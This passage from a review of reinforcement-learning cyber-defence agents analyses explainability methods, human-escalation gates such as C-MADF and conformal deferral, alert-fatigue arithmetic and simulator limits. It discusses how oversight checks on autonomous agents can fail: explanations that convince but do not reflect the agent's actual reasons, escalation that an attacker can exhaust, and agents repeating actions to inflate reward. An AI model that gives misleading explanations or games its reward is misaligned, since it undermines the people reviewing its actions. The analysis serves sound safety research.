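4. For attackers trained with PPO, whose policies do not rank actions by Q-value, it tracks how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions and how far the top action is ahead.

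On a network of 500 machines, for example, the attacker at first valued several actions similarly, including cracking a password vault and logging in by remote desktop. By episode 40, probing whether a machine runs Windows had the highest average value. Goel and colleagues explain this as a strategy of doing reconnaissance first. On networks of 22 and 100 machines, cracking a password vault had the highest average value.

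An average over thousands of states doesn't explain any single action, so this would be of little use to an analyst. The comparison of phases doesn't add much either, because the attacker earns reward by taking over machines and will almost certainly have accumulated more reward once it holds half of them.

The method is much more convincing as a tool for developers. Prioritised replay, which many developers add to speed up learning, made the attacker worse on the two largest networks. The δ values stayed high for longer, which suggests that the program kept replaying odd experiences that no longer mattered. With PPO on the 500-machine network, the policy's spread of probability across actions collapsed between episodes 19 and 25, while reward was still improving. Reward then fell and never recovered. From episode 28 until training ended at episode 50, the attacker's preferred action was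 always to connect to a Git service, which stores source code. The order of events does not prove that the collapse caused the failure, but a developer who watched only the reward would have noticed the problem later.

In another test, Goel and colleagues disabled the attacker's favourite action partway through training. The average δ rose about sevenfold, while the reward fell only slightly. The researchers expect the method to work for defenders too, but have not tested this.

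### Explanations inside the training objective

Goel's method can show a developer that training has gone wrong, but somebody still has to fix it. In *DeepXplain*, Phan and Bauschert (2026), of Chemnitz University of Technology in Germany, made explanations part of the training objective, so the agent scores better when its decisions rest on the evidence that the explanation picks out. They started with the agent from *DeepStage* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026), which was built to defend against advanced persistent threats, which are stealthy, multi-stage intrusions that last a long time.

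The agent's main input is a *provenance graph*, a record of which events on the machines led to which others. Its nodes are running programs, files, network connections and alerts. A link joins two nodes when one acted on the other, for example when a program read a file. *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026), a follow-up to both papers, gives an example in which a Python script reads the file that holds a machine's protected passwords, then a remote-control tool starts and connects to a database server. Each event could be innocent, but together they look very much like the actions of an intruder who has stolen a password and is moving to the next machine.

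Every five minutes, DeepStage does the following:

1. It builds a new graph from logs and alerts.
2. A neural network compresses the graph into 128 numbers.
3. A second network reads the sequence of these summaries and gives a probability for each of seven stages, from no attack to data theft.
4. A third network combines the results with the agent's last action into a running memory, the *belief state*.
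5. The policy, which PPO trains, selects one of 29 defensive actions.

The reward encodes an operational rule by penalising each action for the disruption it causes, rated at 0.01 for ordinary monitoring, 0.20 for killing a process, 0.80 for cutting a machine off the network and 0.90 for rolling it back to an earlier snapshot. These penalties are small compared with the gain from containing an intruder. While an intruder is moving between machines, choosing isolation over killing a process lowers the reward by 1.3 × 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.078, whereas keeping the intruder from reaching the next stage raises it by 0.65. Ignoring later steps, the agent should therefore isolate the machine if that improves its chance of containing the intruder by more than 12 percentage points.

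DeepXplain adds three explanations at each step. The first is a small part of the graph. An existing program, GNNExplainer, gives every node and link a weight between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights until the heavily weighted part is enough to produce the same predicted stage. The second scores how strongly each earlier moment affected that prediction. The third scores how much a slight change in each number in the belief state would change the probability of the chosen action.

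The objective then becomes

J = J_RL − 0.1 × L_align + 0.05 × Conf

J_RL is the original objective. The alignment loss, L_align, compares two lists of scores, each scaled to sum to 1. The first list gives how much each belief-state number influenced the chosen action. The second gives how much each number should matter, based on the graph explanation and the stage probabilities. L_align is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.

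Suppose the policy's list is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the evidence gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). L_align is then 0.5² + 0.5² + 0² = 0.5, so the objective falls by 0.05. If training shifts the policy's list to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), L_align drops to 0.02 and the deduction drops to 0.002.

Conf scores the explanation itself, with a weight of 0.4 for the share of total importance in the selected part of the graph, 0.2 for how far the explanation concentrates on a few moments, and 0.4 for the similarity between the same two lists.

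Phan and Bauschert tested the agent on the DeepStage network, which consists of six virtual machines running Ubuntu and one attacking machine. Caldera, a tool that carries out scripted intrusions, ran variants of ten attack plans. This is emulation with real operating systems, which is unusual in this field, though six machines make a very small enterprise. They compared the new agent with DeepStage plus the same explanations added after training:

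| Measure | DeepStage, explained post hoc | DeepXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 score over the attack stages | 0.887 | 0.915 |
| Attacks stopped before a critical stage | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Explanation confidence (Conf) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Share of the graph that the explanation needs | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Fidelity | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. Fidelity measures how much the model's confidence in its prediction falls when the program removes the parts the explanation marked as important.

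### Better decisions or better-looking explanations

The share of attacks that got through fell by about a third, from 15.3% to 10.4%, so training for explainability apparently changed what the agent did. Phan and Bauschert also trained versions without one of the new terms. Without the alignment loss, the F1 score was 0.900 and the explanation score, Conf, was 0.79. Without the Conf bonus, the scores were 0.910 and 0.74. The alignment loss seems to account for most of the improvement in defence. The Conf bonus mostly improved the explanations, adding 0.12 to Conf but only 0.005 to the F1 score.

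The rise in Conf is weak evidence of better explanations, because the agent was trained to maximise it. One component of Conf can also hardly fall below 0.9 for any agent, because the program keeps enough of the graph to cover at least 90% of the total importance. Fidelity is a fairer measure, since it does not appear in the objective.

The comparison of defences also has a weakness. The results for DeepStage and an older competing agent exactly match those in the original DeepStage paper. Training these agents again would be very unlikely to produce identical results, so Phan and Bauschert probably reused the earlier figures. A difference of five percentage points between separate sets of runs could come partly from chance or small changes in the setup.

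Even if the gain is real, the content of the explanations may not have caused it. Extra terms in a training objective sometimes improve a neural network just by reducing overfitting. Phan and Bauschert could test this by aligning the agent with a scrambled explanation of the same size. If that agent defended the network equally well, the evidence in the graph would not explain the gain.

The alignment loss could also fall without any change in the agent's decisions. To compare the two lists, the program uses two tables of weights to convert the graph evidence into the same form as the belief state. If training also adjusts these tables, it can make the explanation agree with the agent by fitting the converted evidence to the policy, rather than by changing the policy.

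The direct test would be to give both agents the same situations and count how often they choose different actions. Phan and Bauschert do not report this count, or whether the new agent isolates machines more often. More frequent isolation would matter to the people who use those machines at least as much as the F1 score.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what actually determined the agent's action, and *plausible* if a knowledgeable reader finds it convincing. Suppose an agent has learned that B-line usually reaches a certain server on the ninth step, and restores that server on the tenth whatever the alerts show. The explanation "restored because of signs of root access" would convince most analysts but be false. "Restored because this was step ten" would be faithful, but an analyst might well dismiss it as a bug in the explanation software.

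Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the inputs that an explanation names and checking whether the action changes. Plausibility requires readers. The studies measured the following:

| Study | Faithfulness to the agent | Plausibility to readers |
|---|---|---|
| Foley and colleagues | Partly: loss of reward when an input is missing | Not tested |
| Claypoole and colleagues | Not applicable: they describe actions, not reasons | Not tested |
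| Goel and colleagues | Not tested by changing inputs: they relate internal numbers to behaviour | Not tested |
| Phan and Bauschert | Partly: loss of confidence when evidence is missing | Not tested |

The fidelity test in DeepXplain leaves a gap because the selected part of the graph explains the predicted stage of the attack, not the choice of action. An analyst who sees a suspicious chain of events beside the words "isolate this machine" will probably take the chain as the reason for isolating it. But the chain explains the prediction "the intruder is moving between machines", and the policy might have isolated the machine under several other predictions.

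Goel and colleagues' work shows how easy it is to find a plausible explanation for a number. When they compare algorithms, they describe connecting to a Git service as a critical step in spreading through the 500-machine network, and treat its high score as a sign of a sound strategy. When they analyse PPO's failure on that network, they treat the same preference as a sign that learning has broken down. In their introduction, they give it as an example of a low-value action that agents repeat to inflate their reward. Either explanation would sound reasonable to somebody who saw only the chart.

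A language model can widen the gap further, because it writes fluently whether or not it has the facts. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert built DeepFaith because DeepXplain's output is mostly numbers with no obvious meaning to an analyst. DeepFaith converts that output into labelled text and has a language model turn it into a short incident report. In their example, the system gives a 0.78 probability that the intruder is moving between machines. The evidence is the chain from the Python script to the database server, with two timestamps 47 seconds apart, and the action is to cut the first machine off the network. The report covers the stage, the timeline and the reason for the action.

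A program then splits the report into claims and matches each to the evidence. It accepts the report if at least 80% of the claims match, so up to one in five can be unsupported. On average, 92% of claims matched, compared with 68% for the same language model without these controls. In an analysis of 200 reports, 7.5% gave the wrong reason for the action.

Phan and colleagues call this score faithfulness, but it compares the report with DeepXplain's output, not with the policy. If DeepXplain misidentifies the reason for an action, a report that repeats the mistake can still get a perfect score. The score may also count some claims as unsupported only because it fails to match their wording to the evidence. A fixed template that copies its fields straight from the evidence got only 0.72, although it has very little room to invent anything.

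The difference matters in practice if an explanation score decides when a human takes over, as in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A bad decision with a clear and confident explanation could then fail to reach the person who might have stopped it.

### Whether explanations help analysts

The most likely place to find tests with people is Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, the British programme that Revell described. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the UK Ministry of Defence, leads it. One of its projects built a dashboard that shows cyber analysts separately what an agent did, and when, where, why and how it did it. The dashboard shows the actions on a network diagram, with one view for following events step by step and another for reviewing them afterwards. To explain why the agent acted, it uses scenario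 replays, Shapley values and a breakdown of the reward into its parts. For a restore action, such a breakdown might show that the agent lost 1 point for the interruption but avoided a larger loss on the servers.

Revell reports that "anecdotal and user-based evaluations" found that analysts also need visual displays of the context and of possible remedies. The poster gives no number of participants, task or results. None of the other studies discussed here tested explanations on analysts, and Goel and colleagues list this as future work. These studies therefore provide no measured evidence that an explanation helps anyone catch a wrong restore. The closest result concerns incident summaries, not agents. According to Phan and colleagues, Kramer and others found that summaries written by language models alone often left out key details and introduced errors, while those involving a human were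 more reliable.

A useful trial would give analysts a set of proposed restores, some mistaken, and measure how many mistaken restores they blocked, how many good ones they delayed and how long they took. One group would see no explanation, another would see a faithful one, and a third would see one that was convincing but false. If analysts approved restores as often with false explanations as with faithful ones, they would be responding to the style of the explanation.

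Revell warns that anyone designing such a trial should separate the quality of the agent from the quality of its explanations. People who have watched an agent stop several attacks may rate its explanations highly whatever they contain. Another project in the programme had the opposite problem. It combined a neural network with logical rules to identify malicious insiders, and users could query it about individual cases through a clear interface, but it was poor at telling malicious staff from innocent ones. A readable explanation of a wrong answer could lead an employer to suspect the wrong person.

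Explanations can also harm the people whose data an agent handles. Another project in the programme studied attackers who use a model's explanations to reconstruct the data behind it. The best defence it found disguised features and added noisy ones, which raised the attacker's reconstruction error by about 33% on average. An agent bound by a privacy rule would therefore need limits on what its explanations reveal and who can read them. Those limits might remove the detail that an analyst needs to judge a restore.

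## Holding an action back and passing it to a human

An agent that hands decisions to people needs a rule for choosing which ones. The rule has to keep the number of cases low enough that people have time to review each one properly, while still showing them more than a few of the actions that could do harm.

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), of Adelaide University and Australia's Data61, proposed one of the most elaborate rules so far in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework (C-MADF) combines a hard constraint, an explanation score and escalation. It requires the agent to gather evidence before taking disruptive action. This is an operational rule, but it also gives some protection to people whose devices the agent might otherwise cut off by mistake.

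### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a warehouse security camera suddenly sends ten times its usual traffic to an unfamiliar address. An intruder may have added it to a botnet, a group of hijacked devices that flood a target with traffic. Or the camera may be uploading footage it stored during a network outage.

Before any alert arrives, C-MADF learns a *causal graph* from old logs. The nodes are measurements, such as program activity, logins and traffic volume, and an arrow from one to another means that the first directly influences the second. The learning method starts with a link between every pair of measurements and removes a link if the two are statistically independent once it accounts for a few other measurements. On the cameras, processor load and outgoing traffic might rise together only because the upload program causes both. While that program is running, knowing the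 load does not help predict the traffic, so the method removes their link. Further rules turn the remaining links into arrows, and an engineer can add known facts, such as that a program has to start before it can send anything.

C-MADF then builds a roadmap, a separate graph whose nodes are the stages of an investigation: alert, evidence gathering, containment and resolution. People define these stages and the orders that make sense. The roadmap permits a step only if it follows one of these orders and the agent already has the evidence that the causal graph requires for the next stage. An action mask removes any of the agent's 18 actions that don't fit a permitted step. After the alert, the agent therefore has to examine the camera before it can isolate it. If the program has low confidence in a step, the step stays available but triggers closer monitoring and possibly a human review.

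Two policies choose among the permitted actions. The "Blue-Team" policy earns most of its reward by stopping threats. Despite its name, the "Red-Team" policy acts as a cautious critic rather than an attacker. It earns reward for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence, requesting more evidence when a case is unclear, and correctly sending cases to a human. It loses reward for leaving a false alarm unchallenged. Both policies use the same inputs and the same kind of neural network, and differ only in their rewards.

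Suppose that, after examining the camera, they assign these probabilities:

| Action | Blue policy | Cautious critic |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the camera | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Collect more evidence | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Block one traffic flow | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The *policy divergence score* measures how much the two columns differ. Zhang and colleagues allow, among other measures, half the sum of the absolute differences, which ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with nothing in common. Here it is ½ × (0.70 + 0.70 + 0) = 0.70. If the threshold were 0.5, the system would suspend the isolation and pass the case to a person, who would see both proposals, the evidence for and against, the divergence, and the expected cost and benefit of each option.

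Zhang and colleagues interpret a high divergence as uncertainty about the facts. But the policies have different rewards, so they can also disagree when the facts are clear. For example, even if the camera has almost certainly been hijacked, they might differ on whether stopping it is worth losing sight of the loading bay. This kind of disagreement is arguably a better reason to ask a person, since more evidence would not settle it. The analyst can't tell from a single number which kind of disagreement it reflects.

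The published pseudocode also runs the check too late. It tells the system to "simulate or execute" the action, subject to safeguards, before computing the explanation score and comparing both scores with their thresholds. A system that followed this literally on a live network could take the camera offline before asking anyone. This is probably a slip, because it contradicts the main text, where the system suspends execution if the divergence is too high. Moving the check ahead of the action would fix it. The pseudocode also ends the automated investigation once a case goes to a person, and it includes no default action for when nobody answers.

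### The explanation score

The second test at the gate is the Explainability-Transparency Score (ETS):

ETS = w₁ · Clarity + w₂ · Completeness + w₃ · Confidence

The weights add up to 1 and each part runs from 0 to 1. Each part is itself a weighted average of three measurements:

| Part | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether a few inputs account for most of the decision; how well a simple linear formula matches the Blue policy's value estimates nearby; whether the ranking of actions survives small changes to the inputs |
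| Completeness | How many similar situations the agent met in training; how varied the actions in those situations are; how many different inputs contribute to the decision |
| Confidence | How far the preferred action is ahead of the next one; how little its estimated value varies between versions trained on different samples; how closely the two policies agree |

The system escalates if the ETS is below one threshold or the divergence is above another. Zhang and colleagues do not publish the weights or thresholds, and the only value they work out is an ETS of 0.82, which passes. The following examples therefore use equal weights and an invented threshold of 0.75.

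For the warehouse camera, the Blue policy's preferred action is ahead by 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. If the variance of its estimated value is 0.4, that measurement is e^(−0.4) = 0.67. Agreement between the policies is e^(−0.70) = 0.50. Confidence is the average of the three, 0.61. Suppose that Clarity is 0.80 and that Completeness is only 0.40, because the agent met few similar cases in training. Then

ETS = (0.80 + 0.40 + 0.61) / 3 = 0.60

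which is below the threshold, so the case goes to a person on this test as well.

Now take another camera, which is running an unfamiliar program and contacting an address known to control a botnet. The Blue policy's preferred action is ahead by 0.90, the variance is 0.1 and the divergence is 0.05, which gives a Confidence of 0.92. With a Clarity of 0.85 and a Completeness of 0.78,

ETS = (0.85 + 0.78 + 0.92) / 3 = 0.85

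and the agent isolates the camera without asking.

Because the ETS is an average, a high value in one part can offset a low value in another. If the two policies had disagreed completely about the second camera, with a divergence of 1, the agreement term would have fallen to e^(−1) = 0.37 and the ETS to 0.78, which still passes. With equal weights, even total disagreement lowers the score by only about 0.07. The separate divergence threshold catches this case, but no similar check catches a situation that the agent has hardly ever met.

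Some of the measurements also conflict. Clarity rises when a few inputs dominate the decision, while Completeness rises when many contribute. Completeness also rises when the policy takes varied actions in similar situations, so an agent that can't settle on an action scores higher on Completeness but lower on Clarity and Confidence. The meaning of a score of 0.80 therefore depends heavily on the unpublished weights.

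Zhang and colleagues choose the weights so that the ETS matches a target score for each calibration case. They build the target from the correctness of the action, its consistency with the causal graph, and its stability under small changes. They find that high scores go with strong evidence and with agreement between the policies. Part of this is automatic, because agreement is an input to the score. They don't report how often actions above the threshold turned out to be wrong, which would be more useful to know.

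### Results on recorded traffic

Zhang and colleagues tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of labelled traffic from internet-connected devices in a laboratory. They reduced the task to distinguishing attacks from harmless activity. They compared C-MADF with three existing detectors on the same data, and also tested it with one component removed at a time. Each figure is an average over three training runs with different random seeds. Precision is the share of flagged events that were attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the system flagged.

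| System | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-MADF | 0.997 | 0.961 | 1.8% |
| Hybrid Weighted-XGBoost | 0.985 | 0.941 | 8.4% |
| BiLSTM IDS | 0.982 | 0.915 | 9.7% |
| DUGAT-LSTM | 0.979 | 0.905 | 11.2% |
| C-MADF without the causal graph | 0.903 | 0.959 | 59.4% |
| C-MADF without the cautious critic | 0.963 | 0.963 | 21.2% |
| C-MADF without the Blue policy | 0.957 | 0.972 | 25.1% |

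C-MADF beats the other detectors on all three measures. The results with components removed are harder to explain. The cautious critic on its own flagged more harmless events than the threat-seeking policy did on its own, although the critic's reward is designed to prevent this. Zhang and colleagues say the Blue policy keeps the system sensitive to attacks, but recall rose slightly when they removed it. Each reduced version also had a higher false-positive rate than any of the ordinary detectors.

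Together, the two policies produce surprisingly few false positives. If the system flagged an event only when both policies did, and their mistakes on harmless events were unrelated, their false-positive rates of 21.2% and 25.1% would combine to about 5.3%. The actual rate was 1.8%, with almost no loss of recall. Training the policies together may make them complement each other, or many disputed events may have been escalated and so not counted as false positives.

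The published results can't settle this, because they omit how often C-MADF escalated and whether an escalated event counted as an attack, as harmless or as neither. This matters because a system that passed every doubtful event to a human could achieve a very low false-positive rate on the rest. No human took part in the test. Zhang and colleagues leave analysts' response times, workload and how often they override the agent to future work, and they present the results as support for a design principle, not as evidence that the system is ready for use.

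### The same rates on a quieter network

If all the rates refer to the same events, they reveal how common attacks were in the test. Let a be the share of events that are attacks. Then

precision = a × recall / (a × recall + (1 − a) × false-positive rate)

Putting in 0.997, 0.961 and 0.018 gives a ≈ 0.86. The figures for the other three detectors give about 0.85, which suggests the rates refer to the same events. On such data, a program that labelled every event an attack would have a precision of about 0.86 and perfect recall.

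On a working network, nearly everything is harmless. This is what happens to C-MADF's precision, per 100,000 events, if its recall and false-positive rate stay the same:

| Share of events that are attacks | Attacks flagged | Harmless events flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 82,646 | 252 | 99.7% |
| 10% | 9,610 | 1,620 | 86% |
| 1% | 961 | 1,782 | 35% |
| 0.1% | 96 | 1,798 | 5% |

With one attack per thousand events, the system flags about nineteen harmless events for every attack. On a network that produces 100,000 events a day, it would flag 1,894. Spending five minutes on each would take 158 hours, or about twenty analysts working eight-hour shifts. An analyst who dismissed every case without reading it would be right 95% of the time. For half of the flagged events to be attacks, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

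C-MADF would not send all of these to people, since it acts alone when the scores are good enough. But unless further evidence clears up some of the 1,798 false alarms, the gate can only divide them between analysts, who have to check them, and users, who may lose their devices.

The last row may be too pessimistic for an agent that receives alerts, as C-MADF does, because other software has already discarded most harmless events. However, the remaining harmless events are those that look most like attacks, so the false-positive rate would probably rise as well.

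Analysts already have more alerts than they can handle. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) attributes analysts' fatigue to the overwhelming number of harmless alerts. *Risk-sensitive decision-making in security operations center alert escalation under resource constraints* (Kovtun, Huralnyk and colleagues) cites an industry survey in which a typical team receives about 11,000 alerts a day and leaves more than a quarter of them unreviewed.

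A queue also slows down sharply as its staff near capacity. In the standard model of a queue with one analyst, where cases arrive at random and take five minutes on average, an analyst who is busy 80% of the time answers a case an average of 25 minutes after it arrives. At 95%, the average is 100 minutes. Kovtun and colleagues simulated alert queues based on two public datasets and found that the system was near its limit 12% to 14% of the time, with a backlog 34% to 41% larger in those periods. They also say, citing a Verizon report, that peaks in analysts' workload often coincide with real attacks, which is when an agent most needs an answer.

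Zhang and colleagues propose several ways to shorten the queue. The system would group cases that share a cause and a stage of attack, merge repeated disagreements about the same incident, and rank the rest by divergence, persistence and the importance of the machine. A "fatigue budget" would cap the number of cases each analyst receives in a given period and hold lower-risk cases for a later batch. Grouping seems useful, because a hundred alerts about one camera need only one decision. The budget is riskier. If a suspended action waits for the next batch, an attacker can use up the budget with ambiguous activity and then attack. If the action goes ahead, the agent acts without human review when it is least certain.

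### What the guarantees assume

The most important of C-MADF's mathematical guarantees concerns the roadmap. If the probability of taking a transition that the true causal graph would not allow is at most ρ at each step, the expected number of such transitions in an investigation of T steps is at most ρT. For example, if ρ were 2% and an investigation took 20 steps, there would be at most 0.4 wrong steps per investigation on average, or 40 in a hundred investigations. Nobody has measured ρ for the graph in the test, and an attacker who can alter old logs can raise it.

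The guarantee also covers only links in the learned graph that don't actually exist, which may lead the agent to act without proper evidence. The measure ρ doesn't account for real links that the graph lacks, which may cause the roadmap to forbid a response that the situation requires. The proof also treats the stages of an investigation as nodes of the causal graph, whereas the graph that C-MADF learns from logs connects measurements. People supply the stages and their order, so much of the rule "evidence before mitigation" comes from their judgement rather than the data.

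Another proof shows that adding the gate cannot increase the number of disruptive actions against harmless activity. This follows from the gate's definition, because it can only block actions. The same guarantee would hold for a gate that blocked actions at random or blocked every action.

The guarantee against falsified logs is more informative, but it weakens as the falsification grows. It limits the rise in the false-positive rate to the *total variation distance* between normal and falsified data, which is the most that any event's probability can differ between the two. If an attacker's changes amount to a distance of 0.2, a rate of 1.8% could rise to 21.8% without breaking the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues define an attack that falsifies logs by shifting their timing and adding noise, but they give no results for different attack strengths.

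The divergence score has a different weakness, since the two policies can agree and both be wrong. The critic uses the same measurements, roadmap and training data as the Blue policy. An intruder who copies files only while the camera's scheduled upload is running may look harmless to both. The divergence would then be close to zero and Confidence would be high, so the case would never reach a person. C-MADF missed 3.9% of the attacks in the test, and the results do not show how many of those had scores low enough to escalate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using different kinds of model for the two policies. Giving the critic a separate source of evidence, such as logs that the camera cannot alter, would probably help more.

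Recorded traffic doesn't respond to what the agent does, so the test only compares four classifiers and can't show whether the gate prevents more harm than it causes. If C-MADF isolates the camera, the next record is the same as it would have been otherwise. The attacker doesn't move to another device, nobody loses their view of the loading bay, and no damage builds up while the agent waits for a human.

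### Setting the threshold from known mistakes

A threshold is easier to defend if someone has measured how many errors it lets through. *Dual-Threshold Conformal Deferral for Trustworthy Security Alert Triage* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, sets two thresholds using a statistical method called conformal prediction. The operator chooses two error limits, for instance 1% each. The program then scores a set of alerts already known to be threats or harmless, and uses the results to set an upper and a lower threshold. It automatically treats any new alert above the upper threshold as a threat, and no more than about 1% of harmless alerts should score that high. It closes any alert below the lower threshold, and no more than about 1% of threats should score that low. It passes the remaining alerts to an analyst.

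With an RL agent that investigates alerts in a simulated security operations centre, the method automated 73.7% of decisions, with error rates of 0.99% and 1.01%. It passed the remaining quarter to analysts. About half of those alerts were real threats, so the analysts would at least spend their time on cases that needed them.

The limits hold on average across all alerts, so errors could still concentrate on one department or one type of device. If one alert in a thousand is an attack, a 1% limit also allows 999 false alarms per 100,000 alerts, against at most 100 real attacks.

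The method is most convincing when conditions change. In a separate test, four classifiers trained on one dataset had to classify cases from another. After recalibration with labelled data from the new network, the worst affected sent between 79% and 99% of cases to analysts. No team could review that many, but the volume reveals the problem immediately, whereas an agent with a fixed threshold might keep making confident mistakes. However, somebody must first label alerts from the new network.

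Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, set a threshold in a similar way for a language model that plans recovery from an attack. The model is not an RL agent, but the rule could apply to one. At each stage, it proposes three actions and predicts how many further steps recovery would take after each. The program calculates

consistency = e^(−0.9 × variance of the three predictions)

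and abstains if the result is 0.9 or lower. If the predictions are 5, 5 and 6 steps, the variance is 0.22 and the consistency 0.82, so a difference of one step in one prediction is enough to hold the action back. The program then asks for feedback, from a test on a copy of the network or from an expert, and the model tries again.

They chose a threshold of 0.9 after collecting 100 cases in which the model's preferred action did nothing to speed up recovery. At that threshold, at most 5% of such actions should get through. In tests on 25 recorded incidents, abstaining cut the share of these useless actions from 6% to 2%. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary. The C-MADF results leave out this trade-off between useless actions and requests for feedback. The trade-off is reasonable here, but the feedback in the test was a written verdict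 on each action, which no analyst had to produce under pressure.

The check compares only the predicted recovery times, not the actions themselves. If the model proposed isolating a camera, wiping a server and doing nothing, and predicted five further steps for each, the consistency would be 1, the maximum. As with C-MADF's two policies, the program treats agreement as evidence of being right, but here all three predictions come from one model.

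### Learning when to ask

An agent can also use people's answers to learn when to ask for help. Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, trained such an RL agent at Data61. A classifier first gives each alert a priority. The RL agent either accepts the priority or defers the alert to an analyst, whose verdict updates the agent's policy. The system stores these verdicts in a repository so it can handle matching alerts later without asking again.

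On one dataset, the agent deferred 37% fewer alerts than the baselines and prioritised critical alerts more accurately. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cautions that the feedback was simulated from benchmark labels, the accuracy measure was non-standard and the baselines were not disclosed. Analysts simulated this way do not get tired, so their answers do not change with the number of alerts they review.

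The design has two risks that such a test would not reveal. Analysts review only the alerts that the agent defers, so if it wrongly accepts a low priority for a new kind of attack, nobody corrects the mistake. Human mistakes can also persist, because if a tired analyst marks an attack as harmless, the repository lets matching alerts through until someone removes the entry. Sending analysts a small random sample of the accepted alerts would reduce both risks but would lengthen their queue.

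### Asking because of what is at stake

All of these rules ask for help mainly when the agent is unsure. That leaves out the size of the harm if it is wrong. Let q be the probability that an action is a mistake, H the harm it would then do, and C the cost of asking, including the damage an attacker does in the meantime. If the human would give the right answer, the agent should ask when

q × H > C

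Suppose q is 5% and C is 5 points. Isolating a camera by mistake does 10 points of harm, so the expected harm is 0.5 points and the agent should act. Isolating a server that handles emergency calls by mistake does 1,000 points of harm, so the expected harm is 50 points and the agent should ask. The agent is equally confident in both cases, and the ETS could be the same. C-MADF uses a machine's importance to rank cases already in the queue, but not to decide which cases enter it.

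Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a rule in *BlueSTAR*. Their defender combines fixed rules with a language model, and they argue that whether to act on weak evidence should depend on what is at risk and whether the action can be undone. Blocking a privileged account at the first sign of misuse can be right even before anyone has confirmed an attack, because an operator can unblock it.

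Boboila and colleagues also describe a case that an agent should hand to a human however certain it is. An intruder has stolen the password of the domain Administrator, the account that controls a whole Windows network. Resetting the password could break the services, scheduled tasks and saved sessions that store it, and there is no reliable way to find them all. Staff would also use this account to recover the network. The researchers conclude that the agent should only restrict the account, keep it restricted while the stolen password remains a threat, and give the operator enough detail to finish the job.

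An ethical rule could explicitly list the cases that need human approval. For example, an organisation could require approval for any action that interrupts emergency calls or opens private messages, whatever the agent's confidence, and a program could check this without estimating q. The person deciding would still need to know what the affected machine is for. Turcotte and colleagues point out that many organisations hire outside companies to monitor their alerts, and that these companies' analysts have limited knowledge of the customer's business. Such an analyst might see only a server name and a high threat score, and approve the isolation without knowing that emergency calls depended on the server.

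## Whether results from simulated networks hold on real ones

Researchers train and test defenders in simulators mainly to save time. *Beyond CAGE* cites an experiment in which one episode on a small network of virtual machines took 20 to 30 minutes. At that speed, a million consecutive episodes would take 38 to 57 years. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) found that the CybORG simulator computes a step in about 3 milliseconds, a measurement they made for *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, the roadmap from CSET and the Alan Turing Institute.

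Simulators are this fast because they leave things out. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* attributes the resulting *sim-to-real gap* to how faithfully the software reproduces machines, users and attackers, and to how well the designer has framed the defender's task. An agent moved to a real network could keep much of its skill at stopping attackers but still break a rule about users, because users are among the things simulators reproduce worst.

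### What the simulators leave out

In CAGE Challenge 2, the red attacker and blue defender take turns, and every action takes one turn. On a real network, reinstalling a server might take forty minutes, while an attacker's script needs a few seconds to try the next machine. Turns have no set duration, so the simulator can't distinguish a brief interruption from one that lasts all afternoon. Turn-based timing also makes human approval look quicker than it is. If an analyst takes five minutes to answer and the attacker acts every ten seconds, the wait amounts to thirty turns.

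Lohn and colleagues compared four simulators with published catalogues of attack and defence actions and found that the simulators covered only a small fraction of those actions. Once an intruder has root access, blue can evict them only with Restore. A human defender might instead lock one account or block one connection, which the machine's user might hardly notice. Without such options, a rule against interrupting users appears to weaken defence more than it would in practice, because the agent can often obey it only by leaving the intruder alone.

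Tests against scripted attackers understate how much a rule against restoring machines in use would weaken a defence. B-line and Meander follow fixed scripts, so they can't learn to exploit the rule by hiding on those machines. In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) used evolutionary algorithms instead of RL to let attackers and defenders adapt to each other. When only one side could adapt, its scores peaked higher and stayed high for longer than when both could. Defenders that have faced only a fixed script probably have inflated scores too, because their attacker couldn't adapt.

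Simulated restores are also easy and always succeed, whereas real commands can fail. *NASimEmu* (2023) moved an attack agent from simulation to virtual machines, where unreliable connections made some of its actions fail. A failed action left the agent's observation unchanged, so the agent usually tried again, and this worked. A defender that retried a half-finished restore could interrupt one person several times, but only one completed restore would be counted.

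The green agent, which represents users in CAGE Challenge 2, sets off false alarms but has no work that the defender could disrupt. *Building Better Environments* warns that a defender trained without realistic users may learn to stop attacks in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic.

Blue also sees every red action by default, according to *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024), although the bugs that Emerson and colleagues found hid some of them. Oesch's team, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, considered it more realistic to detect a new user account 50% of the time, a new process 15% and a new session 5%. They found that these probabilities affected how well agents performed. They would also make it harder to follow any rule that requires evidence before a restore. If an agent detected a type of intrusion only 5% of the time,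 it would have to break the rule or let most of those intrusions continue.

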